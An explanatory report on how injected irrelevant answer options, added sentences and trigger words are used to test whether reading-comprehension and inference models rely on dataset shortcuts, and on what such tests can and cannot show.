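# Testing for dataset bias with injected distractors: when is it valid to say a model solves a task by shortcuts?

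## What is a shortcut, and what does it mean to solve a task by one?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule for choosing answers that works on one collection of questions but fails on others that test the same skill. A program that follows such a rule can score well with little of the skill. Researchers have found shortcuts in programs that label photographs, read X-rays and answer exam questions. One way to look for them is to add irrelevant material to a question, such as an answer option from a different question, and see whether the program picks it. It is not obvious what a wrong pick proves, partly because "the model solves the task by shortcuts" can mean several things.

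### Benchmarks and two kinds of task

In this report, a model is a program containing many numbers, which developers adjust until its outputs fit a collection of examples. They usually split the collection at random into a training set, which they use to adjust the numbers, and a test set, which they hold back to check the model on new examples. A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed scoring method that many groups use to test their models. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of test items the model gets right. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would reach.

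In multiple-choice reading comprehension, the model gets a passage, a question and a few options. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a benchmark of this type, built from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. It has 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages, and each question has four options, one of them right. In one passage, a girl called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman and says that she cannot pay the postage. She later explains that her fiancé, who sent it, had promised to put signs on the envelope: a cross meant that he was well, and a circle meant that he had found work. One question is why she handed the letter back. The right answer is that she already knew what the letter would tell her. "She had no money to pay the postage" is a tempting but wrong option. We call it an original wrong option, meaning a wrong answer written for the question by the person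 who wrote the question. Random guessing scores 24.9% on RACE. Lai and colleagues put the ceiling for people at 94.5%, the share of questions they judged to be unambiguous and to have the correct answer marked.

In natural language inference, a model must classify whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 such pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, with the help of about 2,500 paid online workers. Their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true. The three labels are almost equally common, so chance accuracy is about one third.

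The workers saw a photo caption and wrote one true, one possibly true and one false sentence to go with it, so they knew each sentence's label before they wrote it. People who do this many times may well fall into habits. Bowman and colleagues had to warn the workers against reusing one sentence for many captions, which happened in a few cases. If a worker always used the same false sentence, a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever that sentence appeared, whatever the premise.

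### Cues, dataset bias and shortcuts

The reused sentence would be a cue, which is a feature of the input that predicts the right answer in a dataset but isn't part of the intended task. Dataset bias is the presence of such cues, which usually come from the way people wrote or collected the dataset. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a cue, succeeds on the dataset, and fails where the cue no longer predicts the answer.

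The definition follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gathers examples from across the field. One model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on the local rate of pneumonia. In another example, the language model BERT beat chance at picking the correct line of argument in a dataset where the word "not" alone hinted at the answer.

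The test set does not reveal this because the split is random, so test items come from the same source as training items. Researchers call such test items in-distribution, and a cue that predicts the answer in the training set predicts it about equally well for them. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing on pictures where position no longer went with shape, which showed that it had learned to go by position.

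The second set of pictures was out-of-distribution, meaning that it differed systematically from the training data. Only a test of this sort can tell the three rules apart. Using a shortcut is different from overfitting, in which a model in effect memorises its training examples, because an overfitted model scores poorly on the ordinary test set, whereas a model that uses a shortcut does well on it. Nothing in the star and moon pictures marked shape as the correct basis for the answer. That was a human expectation, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

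Researchers define "shortcut" differently. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines shortcuts as statistical correlations in the data that let a model score highly without all the intended knowledge. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses the word for correlations in training data that may not hold at test time. Both definitions place the shortcut in the dataset, whereas Geirhos and colleagues place it in the model. A dataset can contain a correlation that a given model ignores, so it is better to call the correlation a "cue" and the model's use of it a "shortcut".

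A related mistake is to treat a score on a dataset as a measurement of the ability its makers meant to test. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a lookup table could reproduce a dataset's labels, yet nobody would say the table understood anything. Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs meant to measure object recognition, where models seem to get much of their score from patches of texture. They accept that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities, and their warning is about inferring those abilities from a score. Misleading cues still matter as models improve. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading patterns to test 15 models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best models often relied on the patterns.

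### Clever Hans

The standard cautionary tale is about a horse named Hans. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans, who appeared to count, add, read and spell, mostly by tapping a hoof. An official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst settled the matter, as he describes in *Clever Hans*, by comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated each test knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31. With number cards, he was right 8% of the time when nobody knew the answer and 98% of the time when the questioner did.

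The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made involuntarily when the taps reached the right number. Tests with large blinders confirmed that Hans had to see the questioner. He answered correctly in 6% of trials when the questioner was out of sight and in 89% when the questioner was in view.

Pfungst also worried that the strange conditions had simply confused Hans, so he alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not. Hans wore the blinders both when he failed and when he succeeded, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Unusual input might likewise confuse a model, so a tester who uses it needs comparable precautions.

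### Changing the question without changing the answer

Pfungst changed the circumstances of a question without changing its correct answer. In adversarial evaluation of models, a tester similarly changes the input so that the right answer stays the same for a careful human, then checks whether the model still gives it. Ho and colleagues define adversarial examples as inputs designed to mislead models but not people.

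A question from SQuAD, a benchmark in which each answer is a stretch of text from a passage, illustrates a shortcut. It asks what one must find to determine whether a geological fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault. One sentence of the passage has nearly the same wording as the question and contains the answer, "the key bed". A rule that picks the sentence with the most matching words will therefore succeed without any grasp of geology. If a tester adds another sentence that is full of the question's words but is about something else, a careful reader still answers "the key bed", while the rule may pick the wrong sentence. Robin Jia and Percy Liang introduced this kind of test for reading comprehension in 2017, and the models of the time often failed it.

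Some testers instead make a small edit that changes the right answer, and look for a model that fails to change its answer accordingly. Injecting an option belongs with the first method, because the tester replaces a wrong option with an irrelevant one and leaves the correct option where it was. The condition about the careful human still matters, because if the new option could be defended as an answer, a model that picks it has made no clear mistake.

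### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a tester adds the option "all of the above" to reading questions that have only one right answer, and a model keeps choosing it. *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias* (Lin, Zou and Ding, 2021) found that such options beat every original option on about 80% of RACE questions. Saying that the model solves the task by shortcuts combines four claims, which need different evidence. The names used for them below were coined for this report.

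The **preference claim** is that the model favours certain inputs regardless of their relevance, here that it gives "all of the above" a high score whatever the passage and question are about. Wrong picks across hundreds of unrelated passages can show this, but a single wrong pick cannot. Even this modest claim requires a comparison with random guessing. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that every model family it tested prefers famous wrong options to obscure right ones. Part of its evidence is a strong negative correlation between answering correctly and choosing a popular option, on questions where all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. The right option on these questions is always the least popular, so random guessing would also produce a negative correlation. The reported correlation supports a preference only to the extent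 that it is stronger than guessing would produce.

The **source claim** is that the model learned the preference from cues in its training data. The preference alone does not establish this. The claim could easily be true for "all of the above", since teachers may add that option mostly when it is correct, which would make its presence predict the answer. But if the option was right in only a quarter of the training questions where it appeared, there was no such cue to learn, and the high score must have come from somewhere else. It could come from earlier training on general text, or it could be an out-of-distribution effect, a change in output caused by input unlike the training data, whether or not the input carries a cue. Lin and colleagues found strong preferences even in models that had not yet trained on RACE.

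Identifying the source of a shortcut requires knowing the training data, which outsiders lack for many current models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studied models whose accuracy depends on a link between sentence structure and subject area. Its authors call their results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the dataset containing that link.

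The **reliance claim** is that the preference produces part of the model's success on the ordinary test set. A model can learn a real cue that contributes almost nothing to its score. Suppose "all of the above" appeared in 50 of the 4,934 RACE test questions and was right in 40 of them (invented figures). Always choosing it there would get only 0.8% of the test right, and the model might have answered many of those questions correctly from the passage anyway. A preference for a much wider class of options could matter more, and partial-input baselines, which are models that see only part of each item, can show how much a model could gain from such cues.

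The evidence on whether models rely on shortcuts is mixed. When Lin and colleagues trained away the preference for such options, ordinary accuracy barely changed, which suggests that little of the score had depended on it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports that training image models against misleading patterns lowered their overall performance, and interprets this as a sign that they may fundamentally rely on shortcuts. Performance would be expected to fall if the models relied on those patterns, but extra training can also lower a score for other reasons.

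The **inability claim**, that the model cannot do the task without the cue, is the strongest of the four and the one readers are most likely to take away. Yet a model could rely on "all of the above" wherever that option appears and use the passage everywhere else. Testing the claim requires removing the cue and seeing whether accuracy drops to chance or only a little. The star and moon network did drop to chance. So did Hans, more or less, which is why Pfungst could conclude that the horse was unable to read, count or calculate. An injected option instead adds a misleading cue to a question that the model might otherwise have answered correctly. The model may score the right option highly because of the passage and still score "all of the above" higher.

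## How does the test with injected irrelevant options work?

The result for "all of the above" comes from a short 2021 paper by Lin and colleagues, who tested language models with thousands of injected distractors, which were irrelevant options taken from other questions. The models date from 2018 and 2019 and are far weaker than current ones, so the paper matters mainly as the origin of the method.

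### How the models score an option

Lin and colleagues tested BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, each in a smaller ("base") and a larger ("large") version. The models' developers had already trained them on general text (pre-training). Lin and colleagues then trained them further on the RACE training questions (fine-tuning).

The models score each of the four options separately. For each option, the program joins the passage, the question and the option into one string of text, with a special marker at the front. The model converts the string into lists of numbers, and the list for the marker serves as a summary of the whole string. The model then multiplies each number in that list by a weight and adds the results to get the option's score. The option with the highest score is the model's answer.

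No option's score depends on the other options, so a tester can add any number of new options without changing the scores of the original four.

### The interference score

The interference score of an injected option is the share of questions on which it scores higher than every original option. For injected option *k* and *N* questions, the formula is

$$T_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_{i,k}$$

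where $T_{i,k}$ is 1 if option *k* scores higher than all four original options of question *i*, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a tester injects "one good turn deserves another" into five questions and the model produces these invented scores:

| Question | Right option | Best wrong option | Injected option | $T_{i,k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
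| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1 |

The injected option scores highest on three of the five questions, so its interference score is 3/5, or 0.6. Question 4 does not count, because an original wrong option scores higher than the injected one. The model answered questions 1, 2 and 5 correctly before the injection but only question 1 afterwards, so its accuracy falls by 40 percentage points. This loss is smaller than the interference score because the model was already getting question 3 wrong, so that question adds only to the interference score.

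With an ideal model, every irrelevant option would have an interference score of 0. If a model scored options at random, each injected option would have an interference score of about 0.2, since each of the five options would be equally likely to score highest. Lin and colleagues point out that if a model makes mistakes without any consistent preference, all injected options should have similar interference scores. Every injected option is tested on nearly the same questions, so a large difference between two options must come from the options themselves. A wide spread of scores is therefore good evidence for the preference claim.

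### Finding the magnet options

Lin and colleagues built a pool of options from RACE passages drawn at random, 300 from the test set and 300 from the training set. These passages had 2,093 questions with four options each, or 8,372 options in total, so a quarter of the pool consisted of right answers to other questions. They never injected an option into a question about its own passage, or into a question that already had an identical option.

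Trying every option on all 4,934 test questions would have taken about 41 million runs per model. Lin and colleagues instead screened the pool on 346 questions from 100 randomly chosen test passages, which cut the number to about 2.9 million.

Most irrelevant options received the highest score on at least one question, but the typical option did so rarely. In a random sample of 1,000 options, the average interference score was 0.071 for BERT-base, 0.070 for ALBERT-base and 0.057 for RoBERTa-base. These averages are well below the 0.2 expected from random scoring, so the models could usually distinguish irrelevant options from the original ones.

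Some testers have worried that such options are too easy for models to reject. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) built multiple-choice questions by borrowing wrong options from other questions. One question asked which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, and the borrowed options were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". They suspected that a model might pick "Norway" simply because it was the only place listed. This concern is compatible with Lin and colleagues' results, because it concerns typical borrowed options, whereas the attack uses rare exceptions.

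Lin and colleagues call these exceptions magnet options, meaning irrelevant options with a high interference score. The strongest, such as "all the above", combine other options and scored around 0.8. An ordinary sentence, "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie", averaged about 0.34 across models.

For further testing, Lin and colleagues chose the 20 options with the highest average score across the three large models, but allowed only three that combined other options. The remaining 17 include proverbs ("misfortune may be an actual blessing") and vague remarks ("may meet with difficulties sometimes"). Eight of them contain "not" or a contraction of it. Negation might be a cue, but to tell, one would need to know how common it is in RACE options and how often the options that contain it are right.

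One of the 20 options, "introduce the topic of the passage", would be a reasonable answer to a question about the purpose of an opening paragraph. Options taken from other passages are likely to be irrelevant, but not always, so some of the measured interference may come from questions that the option happens to fit.

Picking the highest of thousands of scores also tends to overstate the true score. Each score depends partly on which 346 questions the tester drew, and the options at the top of the list were probably lucky in the draw. If every option had a true interference score of 0.07 and the questions were independent, the highest of 8,372 scores would still be about 0.13. This effect is much too small to produce scores of 0.34 or 0.8, though it may have raised them a little.

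The remedy is to measure the chosen options again on questions that weren't used to choose them. Lin and colleagues measured the 20 magnets again on the whole test set and got very similar scores. The 346 screening questions make up only 7% of that set, so almost all the questions were new. This is a good check against luck in the draw of questions, but all the questions came from the same collection of exams, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on a different dataset would favor the same sentences.

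### The attack

Lin and colleagues kept all four original options when they measured interference. For the attack, they replaced one wrong option with a magnet and left the passage, question and right answer unchanged. In their example, the passage is about quantum computers and the question begins "According to the text, quantum computing". The right option is "will work by using transistors". The attack replaces the wrong option "can make computers run by themselves" with the proverb "misfortune may be an actual blessing", and it succeeds if the model picks the proverb.

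Lin and colleagues report the accuracy of all six models on the RACE test set under two such attacks:

| Model | Unmodified | With "A, B and C" | With the sentence about the movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.4% | 9.4% | 38.1% |
| BERT-large | 68.1% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| ALBERT-base | 68.3% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2% | 6.4% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.8% | 16.6% | 65.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6% | 29.7% | 79.8% |

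They summarise this as a fall from human-level to chance-level performance. "Human-level" is fair only by a modest standard. Online workers paid by Lai and colleagues, who doubted that all of them had answered carefully, got 73.3% of 500 RACE questions right. Three of the six models did better than that, but none came close to the 94.5% ceiling.

When "A, B and C" was injected as an option, five of the six models scored below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, and ALBERT-large scored 6.4%. "Chance-level" therefore understates the effect. Scores this low mean that the models systematically chose the injected option rather than guessing.

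The sentence about the movie lowered accuracy much less, and the drop varied widely between models. ALBERT-base lost 35 percentage points and RoBERTa-large lost five. A model is wrong whenever it scores the magnet above all four original options, so its accuracy under attack also sets an upper limit on its interference score. RoBERTa-large still got 79.8% right, so the sentence can have outscored the original options on at most 20.2% of its questions.

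The drops in score in the table may slightly understate how strongly the magnets attract models. Replacing a wrong option with an irrelevant one makes a question easier for anyone who notices the irrelevance, because only three real candidates remain. A model that ignored magnets should do a little better under attack than on the unmodified test. However, both attacks use options from the extreme end of a pool of 8,372, so the table shows how badly a model can fail, not how it handles irrelevant options in general.

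### Where the preference might come from

Lin and colleagues included training-set options in the pool to find out whether they would interfere more than test-set options, as one would expect if a model had memorised particular options as right answers during fine-tuning. The two groups had similar interference scores, except that the training-set options scored higher over part of the range in BERT-large and ALBERT-large. Memory of individual options therefore cannot explain most of the effect. The models seem to respond to features that many options share, but those features could be cues the models learned from RACE or something else about the wording.

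Lin and colleagues also measured interference scores for the 1,000 random options before and after fine-tuning the base models on RACE. The correlation between the two sets of scores was effectively zero for all three models (−0.023 for BERT, −0.021 for RoBERTa and −0.013 for ALBERT). An option's score before fine-tuning thus did not predict its score afterwards. Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overrides the biases from pre-training and introduces new ones.

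The near-zero correlation doesn't firmly support this conclusion, because it would be expected even if pre-training had contributed a good deal to the final preferences. Pre-training doesn't teach a model to score exam options, so the weights in the final scoring step normally start fine-tuning as random numbers. The "before" scores are therefore largely arbitrary, and the models' accuracy at that stage was close to chance, between 22.5% and 31.5%.

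Lin and colleagues also tested an intermediate stage that largely avoids this problem. They trained only the weights of the scoring step and left the other pre-trained weights unchanged. The correlations between these partly trained models and the fully fine-tuned ones were 0.069 for BERT, 0.088 for RoBERTa and 0.231 for ALBERT. These are small, but larger than chance would readily produce in a sample of 1,000, so some of the final preference may come from pre-training, especially in ALBERT. The partly trained models were also poor at the task, with accuracies between 28.9% and 39%, so they may reveal only part of what pre-training contributed.

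Most of the pattern probably took shape during fine-tuning on RACE. That fits the claim that the models learned the preference from cues in RACE, but doesn't establish it, because fine-tuning also changes how a model reacts to unusual input it has never seen, such as a proverb attached to a question about quantum computing.

### The human control

To check that people would still give the original answers, Lin and colleagues chose 20 questions and 10 magnet options at random. They put magnets into ten of the questions, and 20 people answered all 20 online. Accuracy was 90% on the unmodified questions and 94% on those with magnets.

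Twenty people each answered ten attacked questions, and about 12 of the 200 answers were wrong, so people chose magnets at most about 6% of the time. Four of the ten magnets combined other options, such as "Both B and C", so the control included the type that was most effective against the models. The result gives good reason to think that magnets do not usually make a clear question ambiguous.

The control is too small to support much more than that. The two conditions used different questions, so the rise from 90% to 94% may only mean that the attacked questions were easier, or it may reflect the loss of a plausible wrong option. Ten questions are also too few to show how often a magnet is a defensible answer across a test set of 4,934. That risk is real because RACE already contains flawed questions. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *EMBRACE*, examined the 3,498 high-school questions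 in the RACE test set and found that a considerable number failed basic requirements, which include that the marked answer is correct and all the other options are wrong.

The control also doesn't show that people resisted the magnets by understanding the passage. Zyrianova and colleagues cite the standard advice that options should have the same grammatical structure and roughly the same length, so that these features don't reveal the answer. An injected option often breaks this rule. Anyone can reject "Not all of it is man-made Ming dynasty structure" as an answer to a question about quantum computing without reading the passage. The models failed a relevance check that people find trivial. This difference is striking, but the check requires little reading comprehension.

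### What a model cannot check when it scores options separately

The people in the control presumably saw all four options together, as in an ordinary exam, whereas the models scored each option separately. This difference matters most for the magnets with the highest scores, such as "A, B and C". A person can reject that combination after seeing that option A is wrong. The model's input contains the passage, the question and the words "A, B and C", but not the options those letters refer to, so the model cannot determine whether they are correct.

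If such phrases were usually right in RACE, a high score would be a sensible guess from the information available, so part of the 0.8 may come from the scoring method. The sentence about the movie has a lower interference score, 0.34, but that score is better evidence of a failure to use the passage. When the passage has nothing to do with a movie, the model has all the information it needs to reject the sentence.

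Scoring options separately was common at the time. In *Option Comparison Network for Multiple-choice Reading Comprehension*, Ran, Li and colleagues (2019) noted that most models either read each option independently or compressed it into a short summary before comparing it with the others, while people often compare options before they read the text closely. They built a BERT-based model that compares the options word by word. It scored 66.8% on RACE and 66.1% without the comparison, so scoring options separately lowered accuracy only slightly on unmodified questions. Developers who looked only at ordinary scores had little reason to worry about it. Lin and colleagues did not attack a model that compares options, so their results don't show whether the comparison would have protected it.

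Testers still use both approaches with newer language models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) describe them in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*. In the "cloze" format, the model rates each answer as a continuation of the question without seeing the other options. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options labeled with letters and responds with a letter. They found the cloze format more informative for small models, while the lettered format became increasingly competitive for larger ones. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) also describes both formats as common. The interference score works unchanged in the cloze format. In the lettered format, adding an option changes the prompt and may change how the model rates the original options, so the tester has to rerun the whole question for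 each injected option.

Some evidence suggests that a related type of option does little harm when models see the full list. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on exam questions from many subjects, replacing one randomly chosen wrong option with "None of the above". The models kept almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.98 between their scores on the original and modified questions. The correlation could be high even if every model had lost accuracy, but one small model for which they give exact figures scored 63.2% on the original questions and 64.1% on the modified ones. That fits the idea that seeing the alternatives helps a model reject an option that refers to them. The comparison with Lin and colleagues is loose, however, because these models were newer and reasoned in writing before answering. The injected phrase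 was also different and had not been selected from thousands for its power to mislead.

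## In what sense is the test independent of the model?

Lin and colleagues describe their method as "model-independent", which suggests that a high interference score is evidence about RACE itself, whichever model the tester happens to use. But a test can be independent of the model in several ways:

- The tester needs no access to the model's internals, such as its weights.
- The same test items serve for every model.
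- The tester chooses the items without consulting any model.
- The conclusion is about the dataset, not the model.

The RACE test doesn't require access to a model's internals, because a tester only has to see which option the model prefers. It also uses the same 20 magnets for every model. But Lin and colleagues chose those magnets by their scores on three large models. The interference score doesn't describe the dataset either, because it ignores how often similar options were correct in RACE.

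Choosing items by certain models' scores can make those models look worse than others. That doesn't seem to have happened here. The base versions weren't used to choose the items, yet the sentence about the movie lowered each base version's accuracy more than it lowered that of its large version.

A newer model may resist all 20 magnets and still have magnets of its own, which the tester would find only by screening the pool again. Screening again for each model would produce different test items for each, making the models harder to compare. Ho and colleagues use the term "challenge set" for a test dataset that targets one difficulty and allows such comparisons. A fixed list of magnets can serve as a challenge set, but a good result on it shows only that the model resists those magnets. Lin and colleagues' random sample of 1,000 options avoids the problem because no model influenced which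 options went into it.

### Adding sentences to a passage

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduces three tests that add text to the end of a SQuAD passage. They differ mainly in how much they query the model.

In the main test, AddSent, a program first alters the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then takes a fake answer of roughly the right type from a fixed list, here "Central Park", and combines it with the altered question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five online workers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. AddSent tries each of the remaining sentences, up to five per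 question, on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

AddOneSent adds a randomly chosen approved sentence, so it needs neither the model nor its training data. AddAny instead starts with ten random common words and repeatedly swaps them for whichever words most reduce the model's expected score, which produces gibberish. Computing that score requires the probabilities the model gives to possible answers.

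The four main models that Jia and Liang tested scored lower on tests that queried the model more. Their average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the marked answer on a scale from 0 to 100, was about 76 on unmodified passages, 43 with AddOneSent, 31 with AddSent and 7 with AddAny.

Part of this extra loss comes from the selection alone. People scored 92.6 on the unmodified passages, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. Jia and Liang explain that people make occasional mistakes, so taking the worst of several attempts lowers their score even if the added sentences confuse nobody. The same applies to a model, so AddOneSent is the fairer measure of how much a typical distracting sentence lowers the score.

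AddOneSent's design still depends on models, because Jia and Liang based it on a guess that models confuse a sentence that resembles the question with one that answers it. They developed the tests on four systems and then tried twelve others. All sixteen lost at least 20 points with AddOneSent, so the guess held well beyond the first four. But this finding is only about the models, because AddOneSent doesn't use the training data and so can't show whether they learned the mistake from SQuAD.

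### Trigger words

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings of words that push a model toward a chosen answer when added to any input. The search uses gradients, which estimate how much each word change would raise the model's preference for that answer. Computing the gradients requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can try a trigger found this way on any model.

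One experiment used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs by Bowman and colleagues. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89% to below 1% in the two models used to search for the word. The accuracy of a third model, which was not used in the search, fell from 91% to 0.5%.

Wallace and colleagues then found that "nobody" was among the words most strongly associated with the label "contradiction" in the data. They also chose words to test from the word-label counts alone. One model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to about 2% with "no", 1% with "tv" and 4% with "naked". "No" is a doubtful case because it can change what a sentence means, but that explanation doesn't apply to "tv". This version of the experiment is more independent of the model than the search, because the words come from the data, and it links the failure to a cue in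 SNLI.

The link was much weaker for SQuAD. "Because" is the word most typical of the text just before answers to "why" questions, but one trigger for "who" questions contains "how", which never appears in the four words before the answer to such a question. When Wallace and colleagues built twenty triggers per question type from typical words, the best did only slightly better than inserting the fake answer alone. The same search found triggers that mostly match cues in one dataset and only partly match them in another. A trigger's success is therefore not enough to show that the cause is in the data.

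### Predicting errors from the training data

In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) used the data to predict where models would fail. They studied English words whose unrelated meanings need different German translations. In "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988", "spring" is a season, but Google Translate rendered it as *Quelle*, a source of water. It translated the word correctly when "hot" was removed.

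Emelin and colleagues counted how often each context word occurred with each meaning in the training corpus. They used these counts to give each test sentence a bias score, which is high if its words usually accompany a wrong meaning. They trained three kinds of translation model on film subtitles and the same three on news. For all six models, a random mistranslated sentence has a higher bias score than a random correctly translated one roughly 85% of the time. Errors were up to 6.1 times as common on the 3,000 highest-scoring sentences as on random sentences.

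Another possible explanation is that models handle rare meanings badly. Emelin and colleagues checked this and found that 64% to 73% of the high-scoring sentences also belonged to a set chosen for rare meanings. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a general preference for the common meaning rather than the influence of neighbouring words. Both would come from the training data, but only the influence of neighbouring words fits the explanation involving "hot".

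The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Works without internals | Same items for every model | Items chosen without a model | Evidence about the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets of Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AddOneSent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AddSent | Yes | No | No | No |
| AddAny | Yes, but needs answer probabilities | No | No | No |
| Triggers of Wallace and colleagues | Only after the search | Yes | No, except those from word counts | Yes for SNLI, weak for SQuAD |
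| Bias scores of Emelin and colleagues | Yes | Yes, within a corpus | Yes | Yes |

The methods that give evidence about the dataset all work by counting something in it, so the tester depends on the training data instead of the model.

### Testing a dataset without a model

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a statistical test for whether a feature, such as a word, predicts a label more often than chance allows. It requires no model at all. If the feature occurs *n* times, the label goes with it in a share $\hat{p}$ of those cases, and the share expected without any cue is $p_0$, the test statistic is

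$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose a phrase appears in 100 RACE options (an invented example). One option in four is right, so one would expect 25 of the 100 to be right. If 40 are, then

$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/100}} \approx 3.5$$

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 3,700 tries. That is strong evidence if the tester chose the phrase beforehand, but weak evidence if the phrase came out of a search through thousands. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, of which about seven or eight would reach 3.5 by chance. They therefore set a much stricter threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5, which the invented phrase would not reach.

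The statistic measures how sure one can be that a cue exists, not how useful the cue is. A word that appears in 50,000 options, 26% of which are correct, would have a *z* of 5.2 and pass, although following it would barely beat guessing. A tester should therefore report the percentage correct as well as the *z*.

Many SNLI words passed, including some that earlier methods had missed. Gardner and colleagues then checked whether a model had learned such associations. They gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest *z* for each label with the 50 lowest. The model assigned the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-*z* words. They warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural, but both groups were unnatural in the same way, so this alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

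Lin and colleagues report no such counts for their magnets. Without those counts, the RACE result cannot support a conclusion about the dataset, however many models choose "A, B and C".

### Is every predictive word a cue?

Gardner and colleagues assume that no single word should predict the label in a language task. One objection is that nearly every word would then count as a problem. "Amazing" predicts a positive film review because of what it means, so it seems odd to call that correlation a dataset bias.

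*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) develops the objection with sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". Suppose negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Then "amazing" would predict nothing only if exactly half of all the sentences were negated ("the pizza wasn't amazing"), and people don't write like that. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) adds that removing single-word correlations wouldn't be enough. In a dataset of "very good" and "not bad" (positive) and "very bad" and "not good" (negative), no single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the pairs. Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn.

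Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews. They reply that a test of understanding has a different aim, and that a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. This is reasonable, but it means that whether the word is a problem depends on the purpose of the test.

Under Eisenstein's better criterion, a correlation is suspect when changing the word would not change the correct label. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that "pizza" predicts a positive review, as "amazing" does. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" would usually not change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would. A high *z* is necessary for a cue to be suspect in this sense but not sufficient, so someone who knows the task has to judge whether changing the word would change the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that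 clear cases like "pizza" are the less common kind in language tasks. Negation, for instance, can both predict a label and help determine it.

The objection has less force for exam options than for reviews. "Amazing" expresses approval, but no ordinary word means "this is the right answer", since which answer is right depends on the passage. If a phrase is right 40% of the time across unrelated passages, the most likely reason is the habits of question writers. Some phrases are exceptions, since a cautious claim ("this may sometimes happen") is more often true than a sweeping one, whoever writes the exam.

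### What agreement between models shows

Lin and colleagues found that interference scores correlate at about 0.76 on average between models, and more strongly between versions of the same architecture. An option that attracts one model therefore tends to attract the others. They conclude that the attack depends little on the choice of model, which is fair for the models they tested. However, these correlations don't establish that the shared tendency comes from RACE.

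The high correlation could come from shared training data, since all six models trained on RACE. It could also come from pre-training, where they learned from much of the same general text, or from a similar reaction to odd input. Some of the agreement could also be sensible, where an injected option fits the question.

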